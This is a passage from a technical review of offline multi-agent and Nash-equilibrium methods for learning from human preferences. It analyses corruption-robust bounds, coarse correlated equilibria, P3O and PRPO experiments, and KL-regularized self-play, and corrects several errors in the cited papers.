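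Penalizing unfamiliar actions raised scores substantially. On the diversified data, Overcooked scores were 0 with no penalty, 150 with a weight of 1, 239 with a weight of 10 and 240 with a weight of 100. In Tag, scores rose from 4 with no penalty to almost 30 with the largest weight. The experimenters cap the penalty at each step, which keeps large weights from overwhelming the reward. They report no results for an agent that only imitates the data, so it is hard to tell how much the learned reward contributed. Imitation can't fully explain the scores, because pure expert data should be ideal for imitation but led to the worst Overcooked score.

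Another term in the reward model's training discourages sudden changes in reward from one step to the next. Removing it hurt performance in Spread and Reference but not in Tag or Overcooked. The pipeline also scaled poorly to more agents. With four agents in Spread, it did much better than random play (−31 versus −51 per agent), but with seven it did worse (−25.5 versus −23.6).

### When some comparisons are corrupted

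Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, study learning from a dataset that an attacker has tampered with. The attacker sees all n comparisons and can arbitrarily change the trajectories and labels in a fraction ε of them. The learner knows ε but not which comparisons were changed. The players, rewards and labels are otherwise the same as in Zhang, Wang and colleagues' setting.

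A few confidently wrong labels can shift an ordinary maximum likelihood fit a long way. Nika and colleagues therefore use trimmed maximum likelihood, which leaves out a fraction ε of the comparisons and fits the rewards to the ones they explain best. They use half of the data for this step and the other half to estimate values by robust regression. The last step is again to minimize the estimated gap.

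Under uniform coverage, the trimmed estimate is close to the true reward weights in every direction. The confidence set is a ball around the estimate, which gives simple formulas for the highest and lowest rewards. The part of the Nash gap due to false rewards is then at most of order

(H · m/ξ) · ε · exp(H + √log(m/(2δε))),

where ξ measures how well the comparisons cover the least covered direction. Corrupted transitions add a term proportional to ε, and sampling error adds one proportional to 1/√n.

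This dependence on ε is nearly linear, because the exponential of the square root grows more slowly than any power of 1/ε. Leaving m and δ aside, cutting ε from 1% to 0.01% reduces the error bound about 41-fold, compared with 100-fold if the bound were exactly linear and 10-fold if it were proportional to √ε. Earlier work had shown that linear dependence is the best possible for a single learner and for two-player zero-sum games. The factor e^H is much less favourable, at about 22,000 for games of ten steps, and the paper's summary of its bounds omits it.

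The coverage condition for rewards, read literally, cannot hold in these games. The next-state probabilities are linear in the features and add up to 1, so some fixed linear combination of the features equals 1 for every state and joint action. Trajectories of the same length have the same total for this combination, so comparing them cannot identify its weight. Because this weight only adds a constant to every reward, it doesn't affect the Nash gap, and coverage in the remaining directions should be enough.

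Nika and colleagues then weaken the assumption to unilateral coverage. The estimated weights may now be far from the true ones in directions that the data don't cover, so a ball around them might miss the truth. The learner uses a likelihood version space instead, with slack

ζ = 3εnH√d + d · log(Hn/δ).

The first part allows for the attacker, and the second allows for chance, as it would with clean data. For one-step games with four features, 10,000 comparisons and δ = 0.05, the second part is 49, while the first is 600 if 1% of the data is corrupted. The first part grows in proportion to n, so more comparisons cannot reduce the slack per comparison below 3εH√d. The mean squared error of predicted preferences can stay at a level proportional to ε, and the error itself at a level proportional to √ε.

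The resulting Nash gap is of order

(1/√C_R + 1/√C_P + 1/√T₁) · (H^(5/2) · m · d^(3/4) · √ε + H² · m · √(poly(d)/n)).

Here C_R and C_P measure coverage of rewards and transitions, with larger values meaning better coverage. T₁ is the number of steps in a search for the worst reward model. The same √ε appears in results for single learners without uniform coverage. Whether another method could improve on it is an open question.

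The search is necessary because no simple formula gives the extreme rewards in the likelihood set. Ideally, the learner would move through the set in the direction that most increases the Nash gap at the equilibrium. For linear rewards, this direction is the difference between the average features of the best deviation and those of the equilibrium. Neither is available to the learner, so Nika and colleagues substitute the difference between the policies that generated the two sides of the comparisons. They argue that this is accurate enough because those policies cover the equilibrium and its deviations.

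The substitute direction is the same for every player and at every step of the search. If one policy generated both sides of the comparisons, as in Zhang, Wang and colleagues' data, the difference between the two sides is zero on average and the search makes no progress. How close the search comes to the worst reward model may therefore depend heavily on how the data were collected. Nika and colleagues report no experiments that would test this.

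### Coarse correlated equilibria

Both algorithms compute the estimated gap of every joint policy, which is infeasible in all but tiny games. A better search method is unlikely to fix this, because finding a Nash equilibrium with many players is intractable in general, even when the rewards are known. Nika and colleagues therefore settle for a coarse correlated equilibrium, which lets players coordinate through a shared random signal. It requires only that no player can gain by deciding, before seeing the signal, to ignore it and follow another policy.

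For example, suppose a driver earns 1 for crossing a junction alone, 0 for waiting and −10 for a collision. A traffic light that lets one of two drivers go at random gives each an average of 0.5. If the other driver obeys the light, always going averages −4.5 and always waiting earns 0, so obeying it is better than either.

Every Nash equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium, but many coarse correlated equilibria are not Nash equilibria. Each number in the next table is the reward of the player who picks the row when the other player picks the column.

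| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| B | −1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | −2 | 0 |

A is better than C whatever the other player does, so C never appears in a Nash equilibrium. But suppose the signal assigns both players the same action, which is A, B or C with equal probability. Following the signal earns 0.67 on average, while always picking A or always picking B earns 0.17. This makes the arrangement a coarse correlated equilibrium, even though a player assigned C would do better to switch. It isn't a correlated equilibrium, because that also requires that players can't gain by switching after seeing their own assigned action. Zhang, Bai and Jiang's framework covers all three concepts by changing which deviations are included in the estimated gap.

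The weaker concept is easier to compute because simple learning rules lead to it. Nika and colleagues work backwards through the game, and at each step they let the players play each other repeatedly using their estimated values. Each player uses Optimistic Hedge, a rule that raises the probability of actions that have done well and gives extra weight to the latest round. A player's regret is how much more it would have earned by repeating one fixed action throughout. If everyone's average regret is small, the average of their joint play is close to a coarse correlated equilibrium, since regret is exactly the gain from ignoring the signal. After T₂ rounds, this adds a term of order H · m²/T₂ to the bound, and the √ε dependence stays the same.

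Zhang, Bai and Jiang had left open whether any efficient algorithm could learn such equilibria from fixed data. Nika and colleagues partly answer this with an algorithm whose running time is quasi-polynomial, meaning it grows slightly faster than any fixed power of the problem's size. The running time includes the term (m · d)^(log(1/ε)), where ε is the corruption level. With two players and ten features, this term is about a million for ε = 1% and about a billion for ε = 0.1%. Cleaner data therefore make the computation slower, unless the learner assumes more corruption than there is.

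### Private information

In auctions and negotiations, players don't see everything that matters to their opponents. *Pessimistic Minimax Learning for Public-Private Information Games Under Unilateral Coverage* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies one-step, two-player zero-sum games in which each player sees a public context and its own private information, such as what an item is worth to it. The learner needs only lower values because the game is zero-sum. It subtracts a penalty from each estimated reward, estimates how private information is distributed, and solves a linear program for each public context. The policy's shortfall against a best-responding opponent shrinks like 1/√n.

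Hidden information also changes which policies are in equilibrium, and therefore what data the learner needs. In one family of games with K private types per player, the coverage coefficient is 4K, compared with 4K² when both players see everything. Under other data-collecting policies, the coefficient can be larger with hidden information than without it.

In Liu and colleagues' setting, the dataset records the actual rewards and both players' private information, so the result does not apply directly to preference data. Extending it to comparisons would also require specifying what annotators know when they label a pair, since an annotator who sees only one player's private information may prefer a different outcome from one who sees both players'.

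## Restricting the opponent to responses the data cover

The guarantees for games so far require data that cover the equilibrium against every possible opponent. For a language model, an opponent can be any policy over strings of text, and a preference dataset contains only a tiny fraction of those strings, so Gupta and colleagues see no hope of meeting this condition in practice. They show that when it fails, the pessimistic Nash policy can often produce responses that nobody has judged. They therefore restrict the opponent to responses that the data cover well.

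### How an unseen response gets half the weight

Take three responses and switch off the KL penalty. Annotators always prefer A to B, and they have never compared C with anything. The version space then allows these chances that the response in the row beats the one in the column:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| B | 0 | 1/2 | 0 to 1 |
| C | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 1/2 |

The pessimistic Nash policy is the one with the best worst-case result. Suppose a policy gives A with probability a, B with probability b and C with probability c. It is enough to check opponents that always give the same response:

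- Against an opponent that always gives A, the worst function is one in which C always loses to A. The policy wins a/2 of its matches.
- Against an opponent that always gives C, the worst function is one in which C beats everything else. The policy wins c/2.
- Against an opponent that always gives B, the policy wins at least a + b/2.

Since a and c add up to at most 1, the smaller of a/2 and c/2 is at most 1/4, and it reaches 1/4 only when a and c are both 1/2. The pessimistic Nash policy therefore gives A half the time and C half the time, with a guaranteed value of 1/4. Always giving A has a guaranteed value of 0, because C might beat it every time.

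The data contain no evidence in favour of C. The learner knows only that C wins half its matches against itself, so giving C is the only way to guarantee a win rate of one half against an opponent that gives C.

If the opponent can use only A and B, the learner may still give C, but C no longer protects against any of the opponent's responses, and in the worst case it always loses to A. The policy's guaranteed value is a/2, so the learner always gives A, which guarantees 0.5.

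How much worse the unrestricted policy really is depends on γ, the true chance that A beats C. Half of the unrestricted policy's responses are A and half are C, so a policy that always gives A beats it with probability

1/2 · 1/2 + 1/2 · γ = 1/4 + γ/2.

Gupta and colleagues give this as 1/2 + γ/2, which cannot be right. If γ = 1, A would win every match, even though half of the matches are against A itself. The correct figure is at most 3/4, so the example does not support their conclusion that the unrestricted policy can lose to a covered policy by an arbitrarily large margin.

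A bigger example does support it. Suppose there are k unseen responses instead of one. By the same reasoning, the learner has to defend against each separately, so it gives A and each unseen response with probability 1/(k + 1). With nine unseen responses, it gives A one time in ten and has a guaranteed value of 0.05. If A is better than all nine, always giving A beats this policy 95% of the time. Language models have far more than nine unseen responses to any prompt.

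The problem comes from the opponent's freedom to give C. Gupta and colleagues attribute it to cyclic preferences, but the example doesn't need a cycle. In one worst case C is better than both other responses, in the other it is worse than both, and a Bradley–Terry reward can approximate either case arbitrarily closely. Reward-based pessimism avoids the problem by comparing every policy with a fixed baseline, which cannot switch to whichever response is most uncertain. An unseen response then gets a low pessimistic value estimate, so the learner avoids it.

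A strong KL penalty would also weaken the effect by keeping the opponent near the reference policy, but pessimistic methods are attractive partly because they are supposed to work with a weak penalty.

### Which opponents count

With only three responses, the learner can simply forbid the opponent to give C. For language models, Gupta and colleagues define a set of covered policies instead. Write π_D for the policy that produced the responses in the dataset. Any two policies π and π′ in the covered set, and any two preference functions P₁ and P₂ in the version space, must satisfy

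average of (P₁ − P₂)² under π and π′ ≤ C · average of (P₁ − P₂)² under two independent draws from π_D.

If the plausible preference functions nearly agree on the data, they must also nearly agree about a match between any two covered policies. Because the condition applies to pairs of policies, more than one set can satisfy it. One such set contains every policy that gives no response more than √C times as often as π_D does. With C = 100, such a policy can make a response up to ten times as likely as π_D does. The condition can also allow policies that differ much more from π_D if the class of preference functions links predictions about new responses to predictions about old ones.

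This definition refers only to the version space and the policy that generated the data, not to an unknown equilibrium, so it avoids what *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (2026) calls the circularity problem of unilateral coverage.

The restricted pessimistic Nash policy π̂ is the policy with the highest value of

min over covered opponents π′, and over P in the version space, of J_P(π, π′).

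Only the opponent has to stay in the covered set. Let ε be the largest average of |P₁ − P₂| on pairs drawn from π_D, for any two functions in the version space. If the version space contains the true preference function P\*, then π̂ satisfies, for every covered policy π,

P\*(π̂, π) ≥ 1/2 − 2√(Cε).

The proof needs a comparison policy T, the Nash policy of the true game when both players must stay in the covered set. Such a policy exists because mixing two covered policies gives another covered policy. With the KL penalty off, the argument runs as follows:

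1. The true function is in the version space, so π̂'s true win rate against any covered policy is at least its worst-case value.
2. π̂ has the highest worst-case value of all policies, so this value is at least T's.
3. Let w and P_w be the opponent and the preference function that are worst for T. Both T and w are covered, so P_w and P\* can differ about their match by at most √C times the root-mean-square difference between the two functions on the data.
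4. No covered opponent beats T under the true preferences, so P\*(T, w) is at least 1/2.

Two probabilities differ by at most 1, so their squared difference is never larger than their absolute difference. The error in step 3 is therefore at most √(Cε), and the factor of 2 in the theorem is unnecessary. With the KL penalty, the same steps work for J because the penalties cancel in step 3, but the guarantee then applies to penalised values and not directly to win rates.

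Stopping at the root-mean-square difference gives a much better bound. Suppose the functions in the version space differ by 0.01 on every pair in the data, and C = 4. The theorem as stated guarantees a win rate of 10%, while the bound from step 3 guarantees 48%. The theorem's bound also improves more slowly with more data, because ε typically shrinks like 1/√n and taking its square root slows the rate to n^(−1/4). The bound from step 3 keeps the 1/√n rate of Ye and colleagues' theorem.

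The learner has to choose C in advance, which reward-based pessimism does not require. A larger C admits more opponents but weakens the guarantee against all of them. In the same example, C = 100 guarantees a win rate of 40%, and C = 2,500 gives no guarantee. Apart from the need to choose C, the restricted policy recovers the advantage that Jiang and Xie describe for a single learner, namely the ability to compete with any well-covered policy.

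### What the restriction gives up

The theorem gives no guarantee against opponents outside the covered set. If C always beats A in the three-response example, the restricted policy loses every match against C, while the unrestricted policy wins a quarter of them. The unrestricted policy has the better worst-case result over all opponents and all plausible preference functions (0.25 against 0), which is what Ye and colleagues designed it to achieve.

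The disagreement is therefore about which opponents should count. In poker, an opponent will use whatever strategy the learner has failed to prepare for. Nobody plays against the model in preference learning, where the opponent is only a device for defining what makes one policy better than another. If A loses to C in the worst case, that only means C might be better than A. This is a poor reason to give C to half of all users, because C might just as well be terrible. The restricted policy is more sensible here, although if C is good, it will never reveal that.

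The case for the unrestricted standard is stronger when other systems compete for the same users. If a rival model already gives C and people prefer it, a guarantee against covered policies is of little use. But a learner with a fixed dataset can do very little about this, whichever rule it follows. Nika and colleagues describe unilateral coverage as necessary and sufficient for a meaningful guarantee in these games, and the data in the example contain no information about C.

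A newer result puts a price on insisting on every opponent. Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, leave the language model's parameters alone. For each prompt they draw N responses from the reference policy, ask an imperfect preference model to compare every pair, and solve the resulting game among those N responses. If N is large enough, the Nash gap against all opponents, including ones that give responses outside the sample, is at most

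3 · (root-mean-square error of the preference model) · C_uni.

The error is an average over pairs from the reference policy. C_uni, the universal coverage, is the largest average of π(a|x)/π₀(a|x) that any policy π can reach over its own responses. A policy reaches this maximum by always giving the reference policy's rarest response, so C_uni is 1 divided by the reference policy's probability of giving that response.

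For a language model, this number is extremely large. If the rarest response had a probability of one in a million, even a preference model with an error of 0.001 would give a bound of 3,000 on a gap that cannot exceed 1. Hosseini and colleagues also construct problems in which every method has a gap of the same order as the bound, so no algorithm can remove the dependence on this number in general. These are worst cases, and a preference model that generalizes well to rare responses could do much better. Still, the result favours restricting the opponent, because it shows that playing the game among familiar responses gives no useful guarantee against unfamiliar ones.

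### From the restricted game to P3O

It is impractical to check whether a neural network belongs to the covered set or to search the version space for the worst preference function. Gupta and colleagues therefore replace the restricted game with one that gradient methods can handle. They call the result P3O, for Pessimistic Preference-based Policy Optimization.

**Replace the restriction with a penalty.** The opponent may use any policy, but it pays for moving away from π_D as well as from the reference policy π₀. The learner maximizes, and the opponent and the preference function together minimize,

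P(π, π′) − (1/η) · KL(π ‖ π₀) + ((1 − α)/η) · KL(π′ ‖ π₀) + (α/η) · KL(π′ ‖ π_D).

The number α, between 0 and 1, divides the opponent's penalty between the two policies. If α is positive, the penalty is infinite when the opponent gives a response that π_D never gives, as in the three-response example. If α = 0, the formula reduces to the unrestricted objective.

**Solve for the opponent.** For a given π and P, the best opponent has the same exponential form as in the unrestricted game, but with π₀ giving way to a policy m that is proportional to π₀^(1 − α) · π_D^α. Putting this opponent back into the objective removes π′ and leaves, apart from a constant,

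−(1/η) · log(average over b from m of exp(−η · P(π, b))) − (1/η) · KL(π ‖ π₀).

When α is small, the restriction is mild for any response that π_D gives occasionally. Suppose π₀ gives a response 10% of the time and π_D gives it once in 100,000 times. With α = 0.1, the response's weight in m before normalization falls only from 0.1 to about 0.04.

**Bound the logarithm.** The logarithm of an average is awkward to optimize, because a small batch of responses gives a biased estimate of its gradient. For any fixed opponent q, however,

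−(1/η) · log(average over b from m of exp(−η · P(π, b))) ≤ P(π, q) + (1/η) · KL(q ‖ m).

The left-hand side is the result against the best possible opponent, and q cannot do better than that opponent. The last term doesn't depend on π or P, so the learner only has to play against q.

This step breaks the guarantee because the learner now maximizes an upper bound on its worst-case value, and a policy can do well against q while doing badly against a different covered opponent. To keep the bound reasonably tight, Gupta and colleagues build q from a moving average of the learner's own past policies, mixed with π_D as before. They chose this q because the opponent that makes the bound exact has the same exponential form as the updates in earlier self-play methods.

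**Replace the version space with a penalty.** The worst preference function no longer has to stay inside a set. It pays λ times its distance from the maximum-likelihood function P̂, where the distance is the average KL divergence between their predictions on pairs from π_D. The complete objective is

P(π, q) − (1/η) · KL(π ‖ π₀) + λ · distance(P̂, P).

Gupta and colleagues print a minus sign before λ, but P minimizes the objective, so a minus sign would let P lower it by fitting the data worse. If the penalty is on the distance from P̂ instead of the loss on the original comparisons, training doesn't have to load the preference dataset.

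This penalty accounts for uncertainty by allowing more pessimism about comparisons that are rare in the data. For example, suppose P̂ gives A a 70% chance of beating B, λ is 10, and the class contains functions that change the prediction for this pair alone. If the learner plays A against B in the match as often as the pair occurs in the data, the worst function lowers A's chance only to 68%. If the pair is a hundred times as common in the match as in the data, A's chance falls to 7%. The learner therefore gets little credit for winning comparisons that the data hardly contain. A larger λ weakens this pessimism, and as λ grows without limit, the worst function approaches P̂.

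The learner alternates gradient steps on the policy, which starts at π₀, and the preference function, which starts at P̂. In each round, the policy step raises the objective, the preference step lowers it, and the moving average shifts slightly towards the new policy. The learner generates its own responses throughout but never asks people for new labels.

With a moving-average opponent, pessimism also discourages policy changes that the data do not support. A policy wins exactly half its matches against itself under any preference function, so the worst function can lower the learner's score only where its current policy differs from its past ones. If the learner has recently started giving C more often relative to A, lowering C's chance of beating A lowers its score, and the reverse holds if it has moved towards A.

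In the three-response example, every mixture of A and C is then a best response to itself, even with α = 0, so the result of this kind of self-play depends on the starting policy. A learner that starts close to the data policy gives C almost no weight and gains nothing by adding more, so it ends up near the restricted solution without any explicit restriction on the opponent. If the learner instead starts with a lot of weight on C, it gains nothing by reducing that weight.

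PRPO (Pessimistic Reward-based Policy Optimization) is the same algorithm with a Bradley–Terry reward model in place of the general preference function. The adversary adjusts the rewards, and the learner maximizes its chance of beating the moving average under those rewards. If the learner maximized the difference in reward instead, the objective would be close to those of existing pessimistic reward-based methods, with the moving average as the baseline policy.

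### The small games

The restricted objective itself has been tested only on toy problems. Gupta and colleagues set up games with three responses and varied how often the third appeared in the data, from never to 20% of the time. For each setting, they drew 500 pairs, labelled them using a known preference function, and built a version space from intervals around the observed win rates. They then solved the objective from the second step of the derivation, without the upper bound that P3O uses, by grid search over policies, opponents and preference functions.

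They compared α = 0.1 with α = 0 and with the Nash policy of P̂ under nine true preference functions. In one of these, the first response beats the second 55% of the time, the second beats the third 72.5% of the time, and the third beats the first 72.5% of the time. The true Nash policy gives the third response only 10% of the time. Here α = 0.1 did consistently well, especially when the third response was very rare in the data. When the true Nash policy gave the third response more weight, even a few comparisons could be enough for the method without pessimism to find that response and do well.

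The test favours the restricted method in two ways. The score is a policy's worst win rate against responses that make up at least 5% of the data, so it measures what the restricted method optimizes. The experimenters also chose the smallest version space that contained the true preference function, which a real learner could not do because it has no access to that function.

### Summaries and helpful answers

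The larger experiments train language models on two tasks. In the first, a 770-million-parameter model summarizes Reddit posts, and the preference and reward models have 3 billion parameters. In the second, an 8-billion-parameter model writes the next turn in a conversation with a user who wants help, and the preference and reward models also have 8 billion parameters.

The main baselines are DPO, REINFORCE and Nash-EMA. REINFORCE is a basic reinforcement-learning method that maximizes the fitted reward. Nash-EMA is the most informative comparison because, like P3O, it plays against a moving average of its own past policies. The main difference is that Nash-EMA uses P̂ as it is, while P3O adjusts the preference function to disfavor the learner.

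Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google, judged every pair of responses twice, once in each order. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that P3O and PRPO won against each baseline, using the best checkpoint of every method. For the last two columns, the judge's instructions were to prefer helpful answers that are not overly verbose.

| Opponent | Summaries: P3O | Summaries: PRPO | Helpfulness: P3O | Helpfulness: PRPO | Concise helpfulness: P3O | Concise helpfulness: PRPO |
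|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 65 | 60 | 69 | 62 | 60 | 59 |
| REINFORCE | 63 | 58 | 54 | 46 | 60 | 59 |
| Nash-EMA | 66 | 58 | 33 | 24 | 59 | 58 |

P3O beat every baseline on summaries. On helpfulness, it lost clearly to Nash-EMA under the ordinary instructions, and PRPO lost narrowly to REINFORCE. P3O beat PRPO 53% to 47% on summaries and 59% to 41% on helpfulness, which Gupta and colleagues take as a sign that general preference functions have an advantage over rewards.

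Much of this depends on answer length. On helpfulness, answers from REINFORCE and Nash-EMA were 40% to 50% longer than those from P3O and PRPO. Almost all of REINFORCE's answers were lists, as were more than half of Nash-EMA's. In one conversation, a user thanked the assistant for a link to photos of a lake. P3O's answer was that the user was welcome, while Nash-EMA's was a paragraph about the Caspian Sea. Gupta and colleagues chose the sample responses by hand, but this one shows how a preference for long answers can go wrong.

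They attribute Nash-EMA's win to a judge that, like the training preference model, favours longer responses. The reversal under the concise instructions, from 33% to 59% for P3O, fits that explanation. It also shows that the ranking of the methods depends on the judge's instructions, and there are no human judgements to show which instructions are closer to what users want.

The summarization results have the opposite bias. DPO, REINFORCE and Nash-EMA all wrote longer summaries than P3O and PRPO, whose average length matched that of the preferred summaries in the data. The instructions described the judge as someone who prefers "very short and high quality summaries", so some of P3O's advantage may come from brevity. In one sample, a runner asks about pain that began after she had a baby. Nash-EMA's summary mentions the baby, but the shorter ones from P3O and PRPO don't.

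The evidence on overoptimization depends less on the choice of judge, because it concerns how each method changes over time. DPO's win rate against the reference policy fell substantially during prolonged training on summaries, while P3O's and PRPO's did not. Using the last checkpoint instead of the best one raises P3O's win rate from 65% to 72% against DPO and from 66% to 70% against Nash-EMA. REINFORCE with a weak KL penalty showed the classic pattern, in which the reward model's score is near its maximum while the judge's score falls.

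P3O and PRPO did this with a KL penalty of 0.00001, compared with 1 for the best DPO run on summaries and 0.1 for the best REINFORCE run. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports a similar result for a different method, in which a policy trained on a pessimistic reward model did well without any KL penalty. It is unclear how far the summarization policies moved from the reference policy, because the main text of Gupta and colleagues' paper puts REINFORCE closer to it than P3O and PRPO, while a figure caption in the appendix states the reverse.

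None of these language-model results tests the restriction on the opponent. Gupta and colleagues set α to 0 on both tasks because they reasoned that it would make no difference, as the reference policy was similar to the policy that generated the data. Their lists of settings include values of α up to 0.5, but they report no results for the nonzero values.

Such a weak penalty would hardly have restricted the opponent anyway. An opponent that always gives the same response, one with probability e^(−100) under the reference policy, incurs a penalty of 100 × 0.00001, or a thousandth of a win. The opponent stayed near familiar responses because it was built from the learner's own recent policies. The experiments are therefore evidence for combining self-play with a preference function adversarial to the learner. Support for restricting the opponent still comes from the theorem and the three-response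 games.

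## Learning the equilibrium without pessimism

The methods so far guard against errors in the fitted model by looking for the worst plausible model. Zhang and colleagues prove that a learner can skip this step if its objective includes a KL penalty. The learner fits one preference function and solves the penalised game for that function. Its Nash gap shrinks like 1/n, compared with 1/√n in the theorem for the pessimistic Nash policy. The faster rate needs a fairly strong penalty and a stricter coverage assumption, and it applies only to the penalised game. Results for a single learner suggest that pessimism stays useful alongside a KL penalty, because it reduces how much the data have to cover.

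The algorithm has two steps:

1. Code each label as 1 if the first response won and 0 if it lost. Choose the function P̂ that minimizes the sum of squared differences between predictions and labels.
2. Compute the Nash policy π̂ of the game defined by P̂, with both KL penalties included.

Apart from using least squares instead of maximum likelihood, this is the procedure that Ye and colleagues warned would lead to overoptimization.

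In the earlier three-response example, the Nash policy of the fitted function had a shortfall of 0.20 without the penalty. With the penalty and a reference policy that gives the three responses equally often, the shortfall falls to 0.04 at η = 20 and to 0.002 at η = 1.

### Why the error enters squared

The proof reuses the fact that, against a fixed opponent, a policy π does worse than the best response π† by exactly (1/η) · KL(π ‖ π†). Applying this once to each player splits the shortfall of π̂ into two divergences:

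shortfall = (1/η) · KL(π̂ ‖ π\*) + (1/η) · KL(π\* ‖ π†),

where π\* is the true Nash policy and π† is now the true best response to π̂. The first term is what the learner loses by playing π̂ instead of π\* against π\*. The second is what an opponent playing π\* could still gain by switching to π†.

All three policies are softmax functions that multiply the reference probabilities by an exponential. For π\* and π†, the exponent is η times a response's chance of winning under the true preferences, and for π̂ it is η times that chance under P̂. If the exponents of two such policies differ by at most t for every response, the KL divergence between the policies is at most t²/2, which is where the square comes from.

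Let d be the distance between π̂ and π\*, defined as the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all responses and both players. Let e be the largest error in P̂ for any single response against π\*. The exponents of π\* and π† differ by at most ηd, because a best response changes only as much as the opponent does. The exponents of π̂ and π\* differ by at most η(d + e), because the preference function changes too. Both divergences are therefore small if d and e are small.

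It remains to show that a small e implies a small d. Zhang and colleagues compare the conditions that define the two equilibria. The curvature of the KL penalty means that moving both players a distance d away from π\* has a cost of at least d²/(2η), which only the errors in P̂ can offset. Some of these errors concern the matches between the two players' changes of policy, about which the data may contain very little. But they cancel. If P̂ overrates the first player's change against the second player's change, it makes the first player's change look more attractive and the second player's less attractive by the same amount. This property is called skew symmetry, and it holds in every zero-sum game. The remaining errors concern matches in which one side plays π\*, and they contribute at most e · d. Hence

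d²/(2η) ≤ e · d, so d ≤ 2ηe.

Substituting this into the two divergences gives a shortfall of at most (2η + 10η³) times the average of e² over prompts. Least squares has a mean squared error of order log(|P|/δ)/n on the data, and unilateral coverage carries it over to the matches that define e. The result is

Nash gap of order (η + η³) · C_uni · log(|P|/δ)/n,

where C_uni is the paper's coverage coefficient. The pessimistic proof ends with an error that is not squared, so its bound contains the square root of the mean squared error.

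A game with two responses, A and B, shows the effect. Annotators prefer A to B slightly less than half the time, but the fitted function predicts that they prefer A more than half the time. The reference policy gives each response half the time. The table shows the learner's shortfall for two sizes of error.

| η | True chance 45%, fitted 55% | True chance 47.5%, fitted 52.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0012 | 0.0003 |
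| 10 | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| 100 | 0.049 | 0.021 |
| No penalty | 0.050 | 0.025 |

With a strong penalty, the shortfall scales with the square of the error, so halving the error cuts the shortfall to a quarter, compared with a half when there is no penalty. At η = 100, the learner gives one response almost all the time, and most of the benefit of this squared scaling is lost.

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* claimed rates of this order for general preferences in October 2025, before Zhang and colleagues described their guarantee as the first of its kind to their knowledge. The earlier paper also uses the plain estimate without pessimism. In its simulations, this approach performed about as well as methods that construct the policy in more elaborate ways.

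### Solving the estimated game by self-play

Computing the equilibrium exactly can be expensive when there are many prompts, so Zhang and colleagues also analyse an iterative version. Both players start at the reference policy. In round t, counting from zero, each player moves part of the way towards its best response to the other's current policy:

new policy is proportional to (current policy)^(1 − w) · (best response)^w, with w = 2/(t + 2).

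The players move all the way to the best response in the first round, then two thirds of the way in the second, half in the third, two fifths in the fourth, and so on. If P̂ treats the two sides of a comparison symmetrically, the players' policies are identical in every round, so one network can play both roles, which was not possible with pessimism.

The shrinking steps matter when preferences are cyclic and the penalty is weak. With a uniform reference policy and the three groups of annotators whose preferences form a cycle, players who always take the full step spiral away from the equilibrium once η exceeds about 10.4. With shrinking steps, they converge for any η.

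The proof shows that stopping after T rounds adds at most 24η/√(T + 1) to the Nash gap. This guarantee covers the final policy, so the learner doesn't have to store and average earlier ones. But the bound shrinks slowly. At η = 1, guaranteeing an extra error of at most 0.01 takes about 5.8 million rounds, and keeping it below a statistical error of order 1/n requires T to grow like n². Fewer rounds are probably enough, because the proof already shows that the KL divergence from the estimated equilibrium to the final policy shrinks like 1/T. The faster rate is lost only in converting this divergence into a Nash gap.

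### What happens as the penalty weakens

The guarantee weakens quickly as η grows because the bound contains η³. Suppose there are a thousand candidate functions, δ = 0.05 and the coverage coefficient is 1 in both theorems. With the constants in the proofs, the 1/n bound on the shortfall is about 5,300/n at η = 1. Guaranteeing a shortfall of 0.1 then takes 53,000 comparisons, more than the 32,000 required by the pessimistic theorem. The 1/n bound requires fewer comparisons only for target shortfalls below 0.06. At η = 5, this threshold drops to 0.0006, and guaranteeing a shortfall that small takes about a billion comparisons.

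These constants are loose, partly because the theorem allows payoffs from −1 to 1. Even ignoring the constants, η³/n is smaller than 1/√n only if n exceeds η⁶, which is a million at η = 10. Gupta and colleagues trained P3O with a penalty weight of 0.00001, or η = 100,000, where the 1/n bound is useless for any dataset anyone could collect. Zhang and colleagues give no matching lower bound, so a better proof might lower the exponent of η.

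Some deterioration is unavoidable, however, because the penalty now has to protect against errors in the fitted function, as pessimism did before. Suppose there is no penalty, annotators are evenly split between A and B and between A and C, and they always prefer C to B. Always giving A is then a Nash policy. The data cover this policy against every opponent because they compare A with B and with C many times, but they never compare B with C. Through sampling noise, the fitted function may give B a 50.1% chance of beating A. It may also give B a 100% chance of beating C, because nothing in the data contradicts it. The learner then always gives B, even though annotators always prefer C to B. More comparisons with A don't remove this risk, because B's estimated chance against A is still about as likely to be above a half as below it. The pessimistic learner avoids this mistake because B's lower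 value is 0 and A's is close to a half.

The 1/n bound measures closeness to the penalised equilibrium, which can be a poor policy by the raw preferences even when the bound is small. Suppose annotators prefer A to B 70% of the time, but the reference policy gives A only 1% of the time. Without a penalty, the Nash policy always gives A. At η = 1, the penalised Nash policy gives A 1.2% of the time and loses almost 70% of its matches against A. A learner that finds this policy exactly still has a Nash gap of zero. Giving A 90% of the time requires η = 34, which makes 2η + 10η³ about 33,000 times as large as at η = 1.

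The fast rate for the penalised objective becomes slower when converted to a guarantee on raw win rate. If a policy's penalised shortfall is ε, it wins at least 1/2 − ε − K/η of its matches against any opponent whose KL divergence from the reference policy is at most K. A larger η shrinks the last term but increases ε. With the coverage coefficient fixed, choosing η to balance the two gives a guaranteed raw win rate that approaches 1/2 at a rate of only n^(−1/4). This is slower than the rate in the pessimistic theorem, whose bound has no explicit factor of η and therefore allows a weak penalty.

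### Two different coverage assumptions

The two theorems also measure coverage differently. Zhang and colleagues use a pointwise coefficient, which is never smaller than the averaged one Ye and colleagues use and can be far larger.

Suppose there are a thousand equally common prompts, the class makes separate predictions for each, and every pair of responses makes up 1% of the comparisons on its prompt. Ye and colleagues' coefficient is then at most 100. Zhang and colleagues' coefficient is 100,000, because two candidates can disagree about a single pair on one prompt, which makes up only 0.001% of the data. With these coefficients, the 1/n bound at η = 1 is better when the shortfall is below 0.00006, instead of below 0.06.

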